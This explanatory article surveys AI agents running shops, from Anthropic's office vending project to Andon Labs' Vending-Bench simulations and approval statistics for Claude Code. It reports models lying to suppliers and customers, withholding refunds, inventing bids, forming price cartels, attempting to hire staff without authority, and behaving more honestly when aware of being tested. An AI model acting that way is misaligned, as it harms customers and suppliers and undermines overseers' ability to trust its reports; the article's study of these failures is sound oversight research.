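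The shop lost money, partly because the agent was too generous. Employees talked it into many discounts, and it gave away items from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. It offered Anthropic staff 25% off, even though, as one of them pointed out, they made up 99% of its customers. If a drink costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3, that discount turns a 60-cent profit into a 15-cent loss. The agent announced that it would end the discounts but brought them back within days.

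Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. The owner had asked for profit, but earlier training had rewarded something else, and customers could exploit that. This is also objective misspecification, although here the owner lost money and the customers benefited. Other mistakes had nothing to do with generosity. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell online for $15, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

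#### An AI manager with the same weakness

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the project's second phase, which used newer models with better tools and a second agent to supervise the first. The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, set sales targets, and financial decisions required its approval.

Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved roughly 89% of requests to treat customers leniently, and refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 25% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2.50 and a full refund costs $10, so the shop had replaced some discounts with more expensive concessions. Anthropic notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model.

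The shop still became more successful, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic largely credits a procedure that made the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them. This raised prices and lengthened waits, but the quotes were more realistic. Employees had also grown tired of pressing for deals. Anthropic changed several things over the same period, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed.

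### A simulated year with profit as the only goal

In simulations, several newer models have made the opposite mistake, pursuing the owner's profit at other people's expense. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The agent finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and answers complaints. It is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. In a version called Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another, but each is scored separately.

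In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,018. Futurism reported that it formed a price cartel with its competitors in Arena, and Inc. reported that it lied to customers about refunds. Claude World quotes the agent's review of the year, which listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars. The agent also got a 40% price cut after telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, though it had been ordering from the supplier's competitors.

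Later models have not improved steadily. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 engaged in price-fixing less often and that the testers found no deception, but that it also earned less. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the next model, Fable 5, as a step back towards the earlier ones. In the summer, Claude Opus 5 earned $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

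Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) tested three more models in September and compared their conduct with that of earlier ones:

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
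| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, took no part in cartels |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available when it wrote the message, or if its written reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one case, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier for a price of $1.00, which the supplier refused. It then told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the price.

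The agents didn't need to deceive anyone to do well. GPT-6 Astra earned the most of the five, and Andon Labs found no lies. Even the best scores leave a lot of room for honest improvement, since Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI. But a score based only on the bank balance counts a dollar saved by lying to a supplier the same as one saved by finding a cheaper supplier.

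Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also show that eliminating one known kind of misconduct isn't enough. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but it still lied to suppliers and withheld refunds. An owner who checked only for price-fixing would have concluded that the problem was solved.

The agents proposed prices to each other by email, which made their cartels more explicit than the coordination the Justice Department alleged in the RealPage case. The cartels were not always stable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Customers gain when a cartel breaks down like this, even though the agent has broken its word.

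#### When the agent recognises the test

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score reported by mid-November 2026, $16,484. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Fable 5.2 identified the simulation as a test and recalled details of a paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. Its orders were all too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Andon Labs considers this caution only part of the reason for the low score.

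A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on another kind of task, in which the same model had an opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in an added sentence that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The author calls the result very tentative. If it holds, a good record in a simulation is weak evidence of honest conduct in a real business. A bad record may also mislead, since a model that thinks its suppliers are fictional might lie to them more readily than to real people.

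Tests with real money avoid some of these problems. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents compete to make the most profit by inventing and running real online businesses. Among the early results, a shop for funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, and a Christmas business made four sales and lost $177. It is too soon to tell whether such agents would mislead real customers to become profitable.

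### What people catch when they supervise agents

The vending simulations have no human supervisor, but several people watched Anthropic's office shop. An engineer asked the agents for a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January. Both agents were ready to agree to 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts for onions, and Cash cancelled the plan. On another occasion, the shopkeeping agent tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour. A colleague told it that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the pay was below California's minimum wage.

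In these cases people clearly prevented harm and protected something other than profit. They succeeded because they knew a relevant fact and could read the conversation before the agents acted. But Anthropic published the cases as anecdotes, with no count of the bad decisions that nobody noticed, so the cases don't show how reliable this kind of supervision is.

Anthropic also gave the agent no way to pay for purchases, so it always had to check with a person before buying anything. This limit works even if nobody is reading the chat, but it covers only spending, so the agent could still send an email containing a false price.

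#### How often users approve an agent's actions

Many other agents ask for permission before they act. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

New users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With experience, people seem to stop checking every step and instead watch the work and step in when something looks wrong.

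All these figures measure activity, not whether users stop harmful actions. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 would cause harm, and the user approves 930. The 70 refusals could include all 20 harmful requests or none of them, and the approval rate would be 93% either way. Interruption counts have the same limitation, because stopping an agent just before it deletes the wrong files and stopping it ten minutes afterwards each count as one interruption. To find out whether people interrupt at the right moments, researchers would need to know when each harmful action became visible and examine the sessions that nobody interrupted.

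Seymour Cash's approval rate of 89% was close to the programmers', but in the shop's case the records also showed how many refunds and credits the approvals had produced. Those figures measure harm to the owner, but they don't show whether the shop treated its customers and suppliers honestly.

Programmers also have a stronger reason to catch mistakes than the owner of a sales agent may have. They usually have to repair the damage when a coding agent breaks a program, whereas if a sales agent falsely claims to pay $1.00 for a soda, its owner gets cheaper stock and the supplier bears the cost. The email looks like ordinary bargaining, and a supervisor could recognise the lie only by comparing it with an earlier invoice. Andon Labs found such lies by reading the agents' emails alongside their notes and reasoning, and by looking for dishonesty as well as profit. An owner could do the same with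 a random sample of a real agent's messages, but would have to be willing to give up the discounts won by lying.
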